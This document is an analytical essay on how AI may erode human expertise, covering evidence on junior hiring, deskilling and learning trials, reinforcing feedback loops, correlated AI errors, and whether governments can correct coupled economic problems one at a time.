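A firm pays to train a junior employee, but another firm may get the benefit. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, give a formula for what a junior is worth to an employer:

V<sub>J</sub> = (c + λV<sub>S</sub>) / (r + λ + δ)

Here c is the value a junior adds each year, minus wages and the cost of senior staff's time, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, and V<sub>S</sub> is the value of a senior. The firm discounts the future at rate r, and juniors leave at rate δ.

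Suppose a senior earns the firm 20,000 euros a year more than her wage. If 15 per cent of seniors leave each year and r is 5 per cent, V<sub>S</sub> is 20,000/0.20 = 100,000 euros. A junior costs the firm 10,000 euros a year more than he contributes, with λ at 20 per cent and δ at 15 per cent. He is worth (−10,000 + 20,000)/0.40 = 25,000 euros, so the firm has a reason to hire him. If 35 per cent of seniors leave instead, V<sub>S</sub> drops to 50,000 euros and the junior is worth nothing to the firm. Those who leave take their skills to other employers, who benefit without having paid for the training.

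AI can have the same effect even if nobody leaves sooner. Juniors' routine work covers part of the cost of training them. If software does that work more cheaply and a junior's yearly cost to the firm rises from 10,000 to 20,000 euros, the junior's value again falls to zero. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests a similar mechanism, in which AI automates the easily checked tasks that used to justify junior posts and makes experienced staff more productive. The paper cites theoretical work by Ide and by Garicano and Rayo.

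A junior could accept lower pay to make up the difference, but minimum wages and rent limit how low that pay can go. AI might also help juniors learn faster, and whether it discourages training depends partly on how much faster. If λ rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the junior who had become worthless to the firm would be worth 20,000 euros again.

### Fewer entry-level posts

The most detailed evidence on entry-level hiring comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use records from the US payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They divide occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups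 and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose those jobs more often than before. It is largest in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. This pattern fits with AI replacing junior work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

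Interest rates are a rival explanation. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) reports that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Postings for junior and senior roles then fell roughly in parallel. The paper also shows how a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, because nobody replaces those who turn 26. The older groups stay the same size. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI, but readers can check this arithmetic themselves.

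Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its later course. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed occupations kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. In a version of their data going back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8 after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

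Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Supervising juniors is harder from a distance, and they may learn less when they rarely see their colleagues. Lambert and Schindler study 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they test exposure to AI and suitability for remote work separately, each predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they test both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, an economist there, also found no consistent negative effect in AI-exposed occupations.

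Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result with Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. Their gap shrinks only from 17.9 points to 15.2, and it also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. The two teams use different records and define a junior differently, which may explain the disagreement. The effects of remote work and AI may also be hard to separate in principle. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, routine tasks that AI could then take over. If so, a statistical test that attributes the whole decline to remote work understates AI's role.

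The estimate has two larger weaknesses. First, the gap halves, to about 9 points, after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, although this may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Second, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points among ADP's clients but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, which is consistent with no gap.

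The evidence that young people are getting fewer jobs in some AI-exposed occupations is fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the reason is much weaker. Even if the whole 19 per cent gap became a permanent cut in trainees, the stock in the earlier example would settle at 810, not 500. Many exposed jobs, such as bank teller or receptionist, also aren't a first step towards the kind of expertise at issue here. But if remote work is the cause instead, experts will still become scarcer, and slowing automation wouldn't help, though better supervision of remote juniors might.

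### Skills lost through disuse

People may lose a skill when AI does the work for them. Budzyń and colleagues studied this risk in doctors who perform colonoscopies (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) cites the study as showing that doctors who had used AI lost skill and didn't recover it when the tool was gone. In this observational study, researchers didn't randomly assign who used AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of any decline. To show that such a loss is permanent, researchers would have to follow the same doctors through a long period of unaided work.

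Experiments on overreliance test whether people trust AI too much, although they are sometimes cited as evidence of deskilling. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, AI improved the quality of work by 40 per cent on tasks it handled well, but performance fell by 19 percentage points on a task beyond its abilities. The consultants hadn't had time to lose their skills, so they probably trusted the AI too much. A warning may be enough to correct that trust, without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill.

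Neither study gives a yearly rate of loss for a whole profession, like the 2 per cent in the example above. The rate probably differs between skills. A surgeon who stops operating may get worse within months, while an auditor may still recognise suspicious accounts years after she last prepared accounts herself.

### Skills that never form

The evidence is better for people who are still learning, because researchers can assign AI at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a learning task and let only some of them use AI. The AI users then scored 17 per cent lower on a test taken without it, and they hadn't finished the task significantly faster, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user below about 77 per cent of the other group. With only 52 people,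 the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

How much people learned seems to have depended on how they used the AI. Those who delegated the work to it scored lowest, while those who stayed engaged learned more. But participants chose their own approach, so the ones who delegated may already have been less interested or less able.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this experiment with others. In trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a separate trial with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much the writers learned.

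One experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access.

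These trials suggest that AI can harm or help learning depending on whether it replaces practice or improves it. Employers and schools can influence which happens, for example by giving trainees a tool that offers hints before answers. But when there is a deadline, a trainee and her manager will often both want the answer immediately. The trials also measure learning over days or weeks, while becoming an expert takes years. They therefore can't show whether a trainee who falls behind at first will catch up later or never learn enough to notice what she has missed.

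### How the loop closes

A loss of expertise becomes part of a reinforcing loop if it leads people to use more AI. In software teams, for example, developers who don't understand a system make poor decisions about it, which makes the code harder to understand (*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, 2026). If something then breaks, asking AI for a fix may be the team's fastest option, and perhaps its only one. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes a similar loop in organisations that use AI for difficult decisions. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to detect, so people trust the AI too much and check it less, which encourages them to use it more.

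The management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman made an earlier version of this argument, unrelated to AI, in the early 2000s. They called the problem the capability trap. An organisation that is falling behind can either work harder or spend time improving how it works. Working harder helps immediately, so managers cut training and maintenance, and the organisation gradually gets worse at its job. Suppose a team spends 32 hours a week on output and 8 on training. If it stops training, its output rises by 25 per cent at once. If its productivity then declines by 1 per cent a week, it still produces more than before for about 22 weeks, so the decision looks right at first. AI could make the trap harder to notice, because output can stay high while people's own skills decline.

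Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary working paper, turns the AI version into a formal model. Each person has some cognitive capital, k, the ability to reason and check work without AI. Each also has cognitive debt, b, which represents work done with AI that the person couldn't reproduce, check or correct alone. These change from one period to the next:

k<sub>next</sub> = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

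b<sub>next</sub> = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx

Here a is the share of mental work the person hands to AI, and x is deliberate practice. Capital fades at rate δ and grows with practice and with the work people do themselves, ℓ(1 − a). Debt compounds at rate r, grows with AI use, d(a), and shrinks with practice. Debt does not reduce output while the AI works, but when the AI fails or a task is beyond it, output falls in proportion to the debt.

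During a long stretch without failures, people in the model conclude that failure is unlikely. If they start by expecting a 30 per cent chance of failure and lower their estimate by a tenth each period, they expect about 10 per cent after ten quiet periods. They hand more work to AI, so capital falls and debt rises. The true risk of a crisis increases while the perceived risk falls. Meng compares this with Hyman Minsky's theory of finance, in which calm years encourage the borrowing that leads to a crash.

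After a failure, people who still have to meet an output target may use even more AI to repair what the AI got wrong, instead of practising more and relying on it less. Meng calls this the false-correction loop. In Meng's model, it happens only under strong pressure to produce, because AI is less useful to someone with less skill. If a person's skill has fallen by a fifth, output has to matter to them about 25 per cent more than before the failure for their AI use to rise. A developer with angry customers may well be under that much pressure, while a hospital that can postpone routine operations may not be.

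Expertise is also a shared resource in the model. Society can catch errors up to a limit that depends on everyone's combined cognitive capital, and only errors beyond that limit cause a loss. Suppose the limit is the square root of the capital. With a capital of 100, society can catch 10 units of error. If capital halves, the limit falls to about 7. A crisis with 9 units of error would have caused no loss before, but now causes a loss of about 2. Individuals have little reason to maintain skills for everyone else's benefit, so Meng proposes taxing AI that replaces people's reasoning and requiring professionals to pass tests without AI.

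The model shows that a loop is possible, but its assumptions favour that result. The proof that debt keeps rising relative to capital leaves out practice, even though Meng's equations imply that people would do some. If they practised enough, the ratio could level off or fall. AI quality in the model has a fixed ceiling and declines as people use AI more, whereas real AI systems have been improving quickly while their use has grown. Meng acknowledges that the paper simplifies AI progress and calls the size of the trade-off an open question.

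### Fewer errors, worse bad quarters

A workforce can also lose its ability to correct AI because everyone makes the same mistakes. Hatmi simulates a firm with 200 employees that adopts AI without special safeguards, in an essay he submitted to a student prize at Cambridge in March 2026. Average errors fall by 38 per cent, but worst-case quarterly losses, at the 99th percentile, rise by 56 per cent. Measured productivity rises by 54 per cent, so managers see little reason to worry.

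A simple calculation shows how AI can reduce the average number of errors but make bad quarters worse. Suppose 200 people each make one decision a quarter, with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. They make 20 errors on average. If their errors are independent, a bad quarter, two standard deviations above average, has about 28. Now suppose they all follow the same AI, which cuts the chance of error to 6.2 per cent but creates a correlation of 0.05 between any two people's errors. The average falls to about 12 errors, but a bad quarter has about 35.

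Hatmi's results depend on the harsh assumption that the AI becomes less reliable in the same quarters in which the firm faces a crisis, which happens in 8 per cent of quarters. He calls the simulation a stress test, not a forecast. It also provides less evidence about lost skills than his warnings about deskilling suggest. Varying how fast employees lose skill changes the worst-case loss by only about 3 per cent, whereas varying how much they depend on the same AI systems changes it by nearly 14 per cent.

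Lost skill has a larger effect on how well the remedy works. In the simulation, when employees must record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, worst-case losses, adjusted for the firm's higher output, rise by 39 per cent instead of 94. The requirement also reduces output by about 12 per cent. But it works only if people are better than the AI at the tasks the AI handles badly. Hatmi puts the AI's accuracy on those tasks at 55 per cent. Without safeguards, employees' average accuracy falls from 59 to 49 per cent over five years. By then the average employee would do better to copy the AI even where it is weak, so asking people to think first could make decisions worse. A firm that waits too long can therefore lose this remedy without seeing any sign of the loss in its productivity figures.

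### If AI does the teaching and checking

The best counterargument is that AI could supply the expertise that people lose. Contractor and Reyes's result suggests that AI can teach, and it can also review other AI's work faster and more cheaply than any human expert. People have given up many skills without harm. Few engineers can still calculate a square root by hand, for example, and bridges haven't become less safe as a result. If AI can detect and correct its own mistakes reliably enough, a fall from 1,000 experts to 500 might be a saving.

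How well one AI system can check another depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and a second system catches 90 per cent of them, leaving 10. If the second system can't detect half of the first one's errors and catches 90 per cent of the rest, 55 remain. Hatmi cites research that found correlated errors among language models, so adding a second model doesn't guarantee an independent check. Human experts also share blind spots, particularly if they trained at the same schools. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as testing code or comparing a diagnosis with a biopsy, avoid much of the problem.

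Evidence that AI was replacing lost expertise would have to come from cases where expertise matters. High average accuracy isn't enough, because Hatmi's firm has that too. A hospital or tax office could plant known errors, including unusual ones the AI is unlikely to have seen, among its real cases without telling the reviewers. It could then compare how many the AI catches alone, how many experienced staff catch alone, and how many they catch together. If AI alone did as well as the experts year after year, including on the unusual cases, losing some of them would matter much less. If the AI and staff together caught fewer of the errors as experienced staff retired, the AI wouldn't be replacing what those people knew.

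Meng's criterion for teaching is that AI builds expertise if using it makes people better at the task without it. To apply this to a profession, researchers would need to randomly assign trainees to different ways of using AI, then test them unaided after a year or more on cases they hadn't practised. Better scores would suggest that AI can maintain the number of experts even if firms hire fewer trainees, because a larger share of them would become experts.

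Someone also has to know which answers are right. Some fields don't need experts for this. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a growth was cancerous. But the effects of a tax policy may take years to appear, and by then many other things have changed. A finance ministry that wanted to test an AI's advice would have to rely on economists who could work out a good answer themselves, so it would need to keep training some even if the AI seemed to be doing well.

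## Why correcting coupled loops one at a time can fail

A finance ministry that has lost its experienced economists will handle a wave of bad loans less well, and a bank rescue will leave it less money to train new economists. Humayoon's argument depends on such losses of capacity building up faster than governments can repair them by dealing with one loop at a time. Two worked examples, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, can show what that would require.

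### Two loops that grow only together

Suppose the demand loop and the credit loop each have a gain of 0.8. On its own, either loop would multiply a loss by five before it died out. Now suppose that each loop also adds 0.3 of its loss to the other loop every period, because lost spending causes defaults and tighter credit causes job cuts. A loss of 1 that starts in the demand loop then develops like this:

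| Period | Demand loss | Credit loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

The total loss grows by 10 per cent a period, because every unit of loss produces 0.8 in its own loop and 0.3 in the other. The growth factor of 1.1 is the system's largest eigenvalue. It works like the gain of a single loop, and both losses grow by this factor each period once their ratio is constant. A researcher who measured each loop separately would find two gains below 1 and could easily conclude that the economy was safe.

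A government could weaken one of the loops or the coupling between them:

| Correction | Growth factor per period | Eventual total from a demand loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | No limit |
| Cut the demand loop's gain to 0.7 | 1.05 | No limit |
| Halve the coupling in one direction | 1.01 | No limit |
| Cut the demand loop's gain to 0.5 | 0.985 | 50 |
| Halve the coupling in both directions | 0.95 | 20 |

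A single well-chosen correction can therefore stop losses from growing in two coupled loops, if it is large enough. When both gains are below 1, growth stops if the product of their shortfalls from 1 exceeds the product of the two couplings. At the start, the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the product of the couplings is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the losses grow. Cutting the demand loop's gain to 0.5 raises the product of the shortfalls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is just enough, since the gain has to fall below 0.55.

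Much of the damage also remains after the growth stops. At a factor of 0.985, losses take about 47 periods to halve, and new shocks could arrive long before then.

Under the same rule, the coupling has to run both ways. If credit losses hurt demand but demand losses did not affect credit, the product of the couplings would be zero and both losses would die out. Several of the links on Humayoon's list have no clear return path, so they could make a problem larger without making the system run away. Coupling also has to be much stronger when the gains are low. With the earlier rough gain of 0.34 for the demand loop and invented gain of 0.18 for the credit loop, each coupling would have to exceed about 0.74.

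### How large a single correction must be

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease spreads between two groups and they can vaccinate only one of them. *Structure of epidemic models*, a paper on models with possible uses in economics, gives a formula for this case, the type reproduction number:

T = k<sub>11</sub> + k<sub>12</sub>k<sub>21</sub> / (1 − k<sub>22</sub>)

Here k<sub>11</sub> and k<sub>22</sub> measure the spread within each group, and k<sub>12</sub> and k<sub>21</sub> measure the spread between them. In the economic example, a demand loss of 1 directly causes a further demand loss of 0.8. It also adds 0.3 to credit losses, which the credit loop multiplies by five to 1.5. Those credit losses then reduce demand by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. T is therefore 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, and acting on demand alone works only if it brings T below 1.

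According to *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, targeted vaccination has to protect more than 1 − 1/T of the target group, which is 20 per cent when T is 1.25. The economic equivalent would be a policy that cut all new demand losses by more than a fifth, whether they came from earlier demand losses or from credit. Income support for people who lose their jobs might do this, because it protects spending whatever caused the layoff.

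No action on demand could work if the credit loop had a gain above 1 by itself. The loop would keep producing losses even if the government removed every loss of household income, so the government would have to correct the credit loop.

Tuberculosis in British cattle and badgers may be a real example of two loops that persist only together. *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* cites published estimates of reproduction numbers from 1.01 to 4.9 for cattle and about 1.03 to 1.35 for badgers. If these are finite type reproduction numbers from the same area, neither animal can sustain the infection alone. But the estimates for badgers increase with the length of the study, which would also fit with cattle sustaining the disease by themselves. Even with decades of data on a single disease, it's hard to tell whether one loop can persist without the other.

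None of this makes the order of correction very important. Suppose the government cuts the demand loop's gain to 0.7 and needs another five periods to cut the credit loop's gain to 0.5. Losses grow by about 30 per cent in the meantime, then shrink by about 8 per cent a period. The delay makes the problem larger, but it can still be fixed because nothing in the example weakens the government's ability to act. The main danger is that politicians may see losses still growing after the first cut, decide it has failed and reverse it.

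### When problems weaken their own remedies

Suppose a government has two backlogs, one of bad loans and one of unpaid benefit claims. Each measures 3 units on a common scale and grows by 10 per cent a period if nobody deals with it. One team restructures loans and another pays claims. Each team could remove 1 unit a period if the backlogs didn't take up money and senior officials' time. Every outstanding unit reduces that capacity by 0.1, so each team removes 1 − 0.1S units a period, where S is the total of both backlogs.

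If only the loan backlog L exists, it changes each period by:

0.1L − (1 − 0.1L) = 0.2L − 1

This is negative as long as L is below 5, so the team can clear a backlog of 3. If we treat time as continuous, L = 5 − 2e<sup>0.2t</sup>, which reaches zero after about 4.6 periods. The same is true of the claims backlog.

With both backlogs, each team starts with a strength of only 0.4. Suppose the government deals with loans first. The claims backlog grows to 3e<sup>0.1t</sup>, and the loan backlog changes by 0.2L + 0.1 × 3e<sup>0.1t</sup> − 1. Starting from 3, the solution is:

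L = 5 − 3e<sup>0.1t</sup> + e<sup>0.2t</sup>

The loan backlog falls to 2.75 after about four periods and then grows again, because the claims backlog has taken up so much of the government's capacity. The two backlogs add up to S = 5 + e<sup>0.2t</sup>, which reaches 10 after about 8 periods. At that point, neither team can remove anything.

If both teams work at once, the total changes by 0.1S − 2(1 − 0.1S) = 0.3S − 2. Starting from 6, it falls to zero after about 7.7 periods.

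| Period | Loans first: loan backlog | Loans first: claims backlog | Loans first: strength of each team | Both at once: each backlog | Both at once: strength of each team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.66 | 0.35 | 2.73 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 4.48 | 0.28 | 2.23 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 2.85 | 5.47 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 3.28 | 6.68 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

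A minister responsible only for loans would see four periods of slow progress while the total got worse. If the government noticed after two periods, it could still clear both backlogs by putting the idle team to work.

### Exactly when the order matters

The result changes if one team has to do both jobs. The total backlog, S, then changes by 0.2S − 1 however the team divides its time. S grows whenever it is above 5, and it starts at 6, so it grows from the beginning. If the team splits its time equally, both backlogs grow from the beginning. If it starts with loans, the loan backlog falls for a while, but the total grows just as it does with an equal split. Parallel correction helps only because it uses an instrument that would otherwise be idle.

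Working in turn therefore fails where working on both succeeds if three things are true:

- The government has a separate instrument for each problem, and working in turn leaves one of them idle.
- The total harm reduces the strength of every instrument.
- The total lies between two thresholds. In this example they are 5, the most that one team at a time can handle, and 6.67, the most that both can handle together.

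Below 5, both methods work, but two backlogs of 2.4 take about 16 periods to clear one at a time and about 4 together. Above 6.67, both fail. Two untreated backlogs of 3 would pass that point after about one period, so a government could lose its chance to clear them while still deciding what to do.

The condition on falling strength determines where the thresholds are, but the argument doesn't require it. If each team could always remove a full unit, the thresholds would be 10 and 20, and the government could clear the two backlogs of 3 one after the other in about 9.2 periods. It would still fail with two backlogs of 6, because the untreated one would have grown to 15 by the time the other was gone. The argument does require the untreated problem to grow. If neither backlog grew, the two thresholds would be the same, and the order wouldn't affect whether the government succeeded.

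This result only partly supports Humayoon. As he says, the drain on corrective resources makes failure possible at much smaller sizes, but it also narrows the range in which parallel correction succeeds and correcting one loop at a time fails. If each unit of backlog reduced a team's strength by 0.3 instead of 0.1, correcting one loop at a time would fail above 2.5, and parallel correction would fail above 2.86. A stronger drain therefore makes the outcome depend more on acting while the problems are still small.

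The order can also matter if the government has to clear the backlogs one at a time. Suppose each backlog starts at 2.4, and the loan backlog grows by 15 per cent a period and the claims backlog by 5 per cent. If the government deals with loans first, it clears both in about 12 periods. If it deals with claims first, the loan backlog reaches 5.4 by the time the claims are cleared, which is more than the 4 that the loan team can handle. A government might well choose claims first, since unpaid claimants complain sooner than lenders with doubtful loans.

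The weakest part of the example is the total S, which adds bad loans to unpaid claims as if they had a common unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly rejects combining different paths to extreme AI disasters in one universal equation. It also notes that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery. That is a reason to expect different problems to draw on the same resources. A real test would have to measure how much each problem takes from a particular resource, such as the time of the officials who work on both.

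### Evidence from overloaded organisations

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models a similar process in organisations. It deals with interruptions that are unexpected but that people already know how to handle. These build up in a backlog until someone resolves them. Up to a point, the stress of a growing backlog makes people work faster, which brings the backlog back down. Beyond that point, more stress makes people slower and more likely to miss things, so the backlog grows faster.

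One of Rudolph and Repenning's cases is the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Beforehand, one crew faced a diversion to an unfamiliar airport, a legal limit on working hours, drifting cloud, a narrow runway and unclear radio messages. Each problem was manageable alone, but Rudolph and Repenning argue that the number of problems mattered as well as how unusual each one was.

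This supports the idea that ordinary problems can overwhelm the people dealing with them. It's weaker evidence about governments, because a ministry has months or years to respond and can bring in staff, while a crew has minutes and can't hire anyone. Rudolph and Repenning also built their theory from past accidents, so it explains how overload could cause a disaster but doesn't show how often overloaded organisations cope.

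### As many instruments as targets

In the early 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out the rule that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as targets. A central bank with one interest rate generally can't hit targets for both inflation and unemployment. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* finds that even a central bank that includes employment in its interest-rate rule will generally miss both targets.

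One correction was enough for two loops in the coupled-loop example because stopping growth is a single target, which one instrument can achieve. Bringing household incomes and bank losses to particular levels by a particular date involves two targets, so under the rule it requires two instruments.

Tinbergen's rule allows governments to deal with several targets together. Suppose households need 6 billion euros of relief and banks also need 6 billion. Each billion paid to households saves the banks 0.5 billion in losses, because people repay more of their debts. Each billion given to the banks saves households 0.2 billion through cheaper credit. Two ministries that ignored each other would spend 12 billion. Once both effects are counted, the right amounts are about 5.3 billion for households and 3.3 billion for banks.

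Ministries could also find these amounts by taking turns. They would start with 6 billion for households, which leaves the banks needing 3 billion. With that support for the banks, households need only 5.4 billion, so the banks need 3.3 billion, and after a few rounds the figures hardly change. Taking turns works here because the instruments have fairly weak side effects and the ministries keep revising their earlier decisions.

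The rule also concerns whether a government can reach its targets, not whether it can reach them in time. Two taxes that fall on the same people in the same way may amount to one instrument, and an instrument at its limit no longer counts. A government that has depleted its loan team's capacity therefore still has two programmes on paper, but it has lost an instrument in Tinbergen's sense.

### How engineers close one loop at a time

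Engineers who run boilers, paper machines or chemical plants often have to control many quantities at once. Each controller measures one quantity and adjusts one input, forming a balancing loop. *Interaction*, a textbook chapter, explains that engineers can often treat even large systems loop by loop because the effects between loops are negligible. Grosdidier (1986) warns that ignoring larger effects can worsen performance or even make the whole system unstable.

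*Interaction* gives an example with two inputs, A and B, and two outputs. In the long run, a unit of A raises both outputs by 1, while a unit of B raises output 1 by 2 and output 2 by 1. Suppose one controller uses A to correct output 1 and another uses B to correct output 2. If they take turns fully correcting their own outputs, each correction disturbs the other output so much that the error doubles every round. If they swap inputs and nothing else changes, the error halves every round.

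Engineers use a number called the relative gain to detect this problem. It is an input's effect when the other loop is off, divided by its effect when the other loop works perfectly. A value of 1 means no interaction. The relative gain is about 1.1 for the two ministries, −1 for the bad assignment and 2 for the good one. A negative value means switching on one loop reverses the effect of the other's input. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström advise engineers to avoid such pairings and control the loops jointly. A government could have the same problem if, for example, it gave a job-protection target to an agency whose main tool also strained the banks.

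Hovd and Skogestad (1994), in *Sequential Design of Decentralized Controllers*, describe closing loops one after another as probably the most common design method in practice. The method is simple because engineers design only one controller at a time. It's also fairly safe because they check that the system is stable after each step, and the system stays stable if they switch loops off in reverse order. But the result can depend on the order in which they close the loops, and closing a later loop can disturb an earlier one, so they may have to redesign the earlier controller.

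The usual rule is to close the fastest loops first, because slower ones will disturb them less. Hovd and Skogestad add that this doesn't always protect a fast loop if a slower one strongly affects the same output. They improve the method by estimating, before designing each controller, how the loops still open will affect it. In their examples, this worked almost as well as designing all the controllers together. This is good evidence that interacting loops don't always need simultaneous correction, but correcting them in sequence requires planning for the later steps.

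*Interaction* includes an exception, a system in which each output at first moves the wrong way when its own controller acts. Either loop alone can therefore respond only slowly, but the system responds very fast when both are closed. An engineer who insisted on getting one loop right before starting on the other would never discover the fast response. However, the system becomes unstable if either loop breaks. A package of policies that works only as a whole would have the same weakness if a court or a new government removed part of it.

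Sequential correction is more likely to work in engineering than in government, for two reasons. Engineers usually have a good model of the system they are controlling, and they can test it. Their controllers also keep running after the engineers move on, whereas a government that moves on often takes the money and staff with it. In the backlog example, the loan and claims teams could work at the same time, so the failure comes from the decision to let one of them wait.

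### Three channels in financial markets

The closest formal result on AI comes from finance. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen, April 2026), which has the same title as the earlier report by Cecchetti and colleagues, models investors who can use AI or their own judgement. In the model, risk comes through three channels. AI systems make similar errors, so investors trade in the same direction. Prices then affect the businesses the AI is valuing, for example through credit, which makes its predictions partly self-fulfilling. Investors who rely on AI also gradually lose their own skill.

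The authors combine the share of investors using AI (φ), the similarity of their errors (ρ), the feedback from prices (β) and the effect of trades on prices (λ′) in one number:

r = φρβ / λ′

They call r a coupling, but it works like a loop gain because it multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − r). They estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. At these values, the loop amplifies losses but doesn't make them grow without limit. The estimate is uncertain because the measure of price feedback can't separate AI's effect on businesses from ordinary learning by investors.

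Their result on "policy non-separability" means that a regulator can't adjust one channel and expect the others to stay where they were. For example, limiting how similar AI systems can be changes how many investors want to use AI, which changes the feedback from prices and the rate at which people lose skill.

But that doesn't mean a single rule must fail. If the limit makes AI less attractive, it may reduce all three risks at once. The formula also multiplies the channels together, so halving any of φ, ρ or β halves r if everything else stays the same. Another of the paper's theorems strengthens the case for a single correction. It shows that investors don't get stuck in the trap without similar errors, that the trap does no extra damage in extreme events without feedback from prices, and that the trap is fully reversible without the loss of skill.

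Meng and Chen also simulate several rules one at a time. Making investors keep some weight on human judgement reduces volatility by 26 per cent, more than any other single rule. Requiring more varied AI systems helps modestly. Slowing down trading makes matters worse, because fast AI traders withdraw and slower ones can't replace them, whereas the mathematical version of the model predicted a slight improvement. A regulator who introduced rules individually, starting with slower trading, would lose time and perhaps support for the rules that work.

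### A slower way back

The model also has hysteresis, meaning that undoing the cause doesn't immediately undo the effect. In the simulation, the market takes about 8 years to move from varied strategies to similar ones, and more than 15 years to return after the pressure to conform ends. By then investors have lost some of the skill they would need to work without AI.

In the backlog example, by contrast, each team recovers as soon as the total falls. If the teams recovered slowly, as the number of experts does after years of reduced hiring, a government could clear the loans and still lack the people to clear the claims. The hysteresis result is therefore a reason to protect expertise early, whatever order a government chooses for its other corrections.

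It is unclear how much weight the paper deserves. Its general theorem assumes that skill declines whenever people rely on AI at all, which is already most of the conclusion. The simulation is also hard to interpret, because the symbol for the size of human errors should rise as skill declines, but the results have it falling to a minimum of 0.01 in one place and rising about sixfold in another. The authors acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish a real loss of skill from a sensible decision to pay attention to other things, which people could reverse much faster.

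### When one at a time is good enough

A crisis can increase a government's capacity. Parliaments pass emergency budgets, agencies hire staff, and voters accept measures they would have rejected a year earlier. In the backlog example, suppose the government deals with loans first but can raise the full strength of its teams from 1 to 1.3. One team at a time can then handle a total of 6.5 instead of 5. That is enough only if the increase arrives within two periods, because after that the total has already passed 6.5. Doubling the teams' strength would work at almost any time in the first eight periods.

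The objection therefore depends on speed as much as on political will. Chen estimates that existing unemployment insurance and progressive taxes respond within about half a year, while new transfer programmes and tax changes take one to three years. In the stress test, with AI capability growing by 20 per cent a year, the labour share falls by more than 40 per cent when transfers are small and arrive more than two years late. Transfers about three times as large, with a delay of half a year, keep the labour share above 40 per cent. Since size and speed change together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from speed. Chen also notes that the fast programmes were designed for ordinary recessions, so they may run out before permanently displaced workers have found other work.

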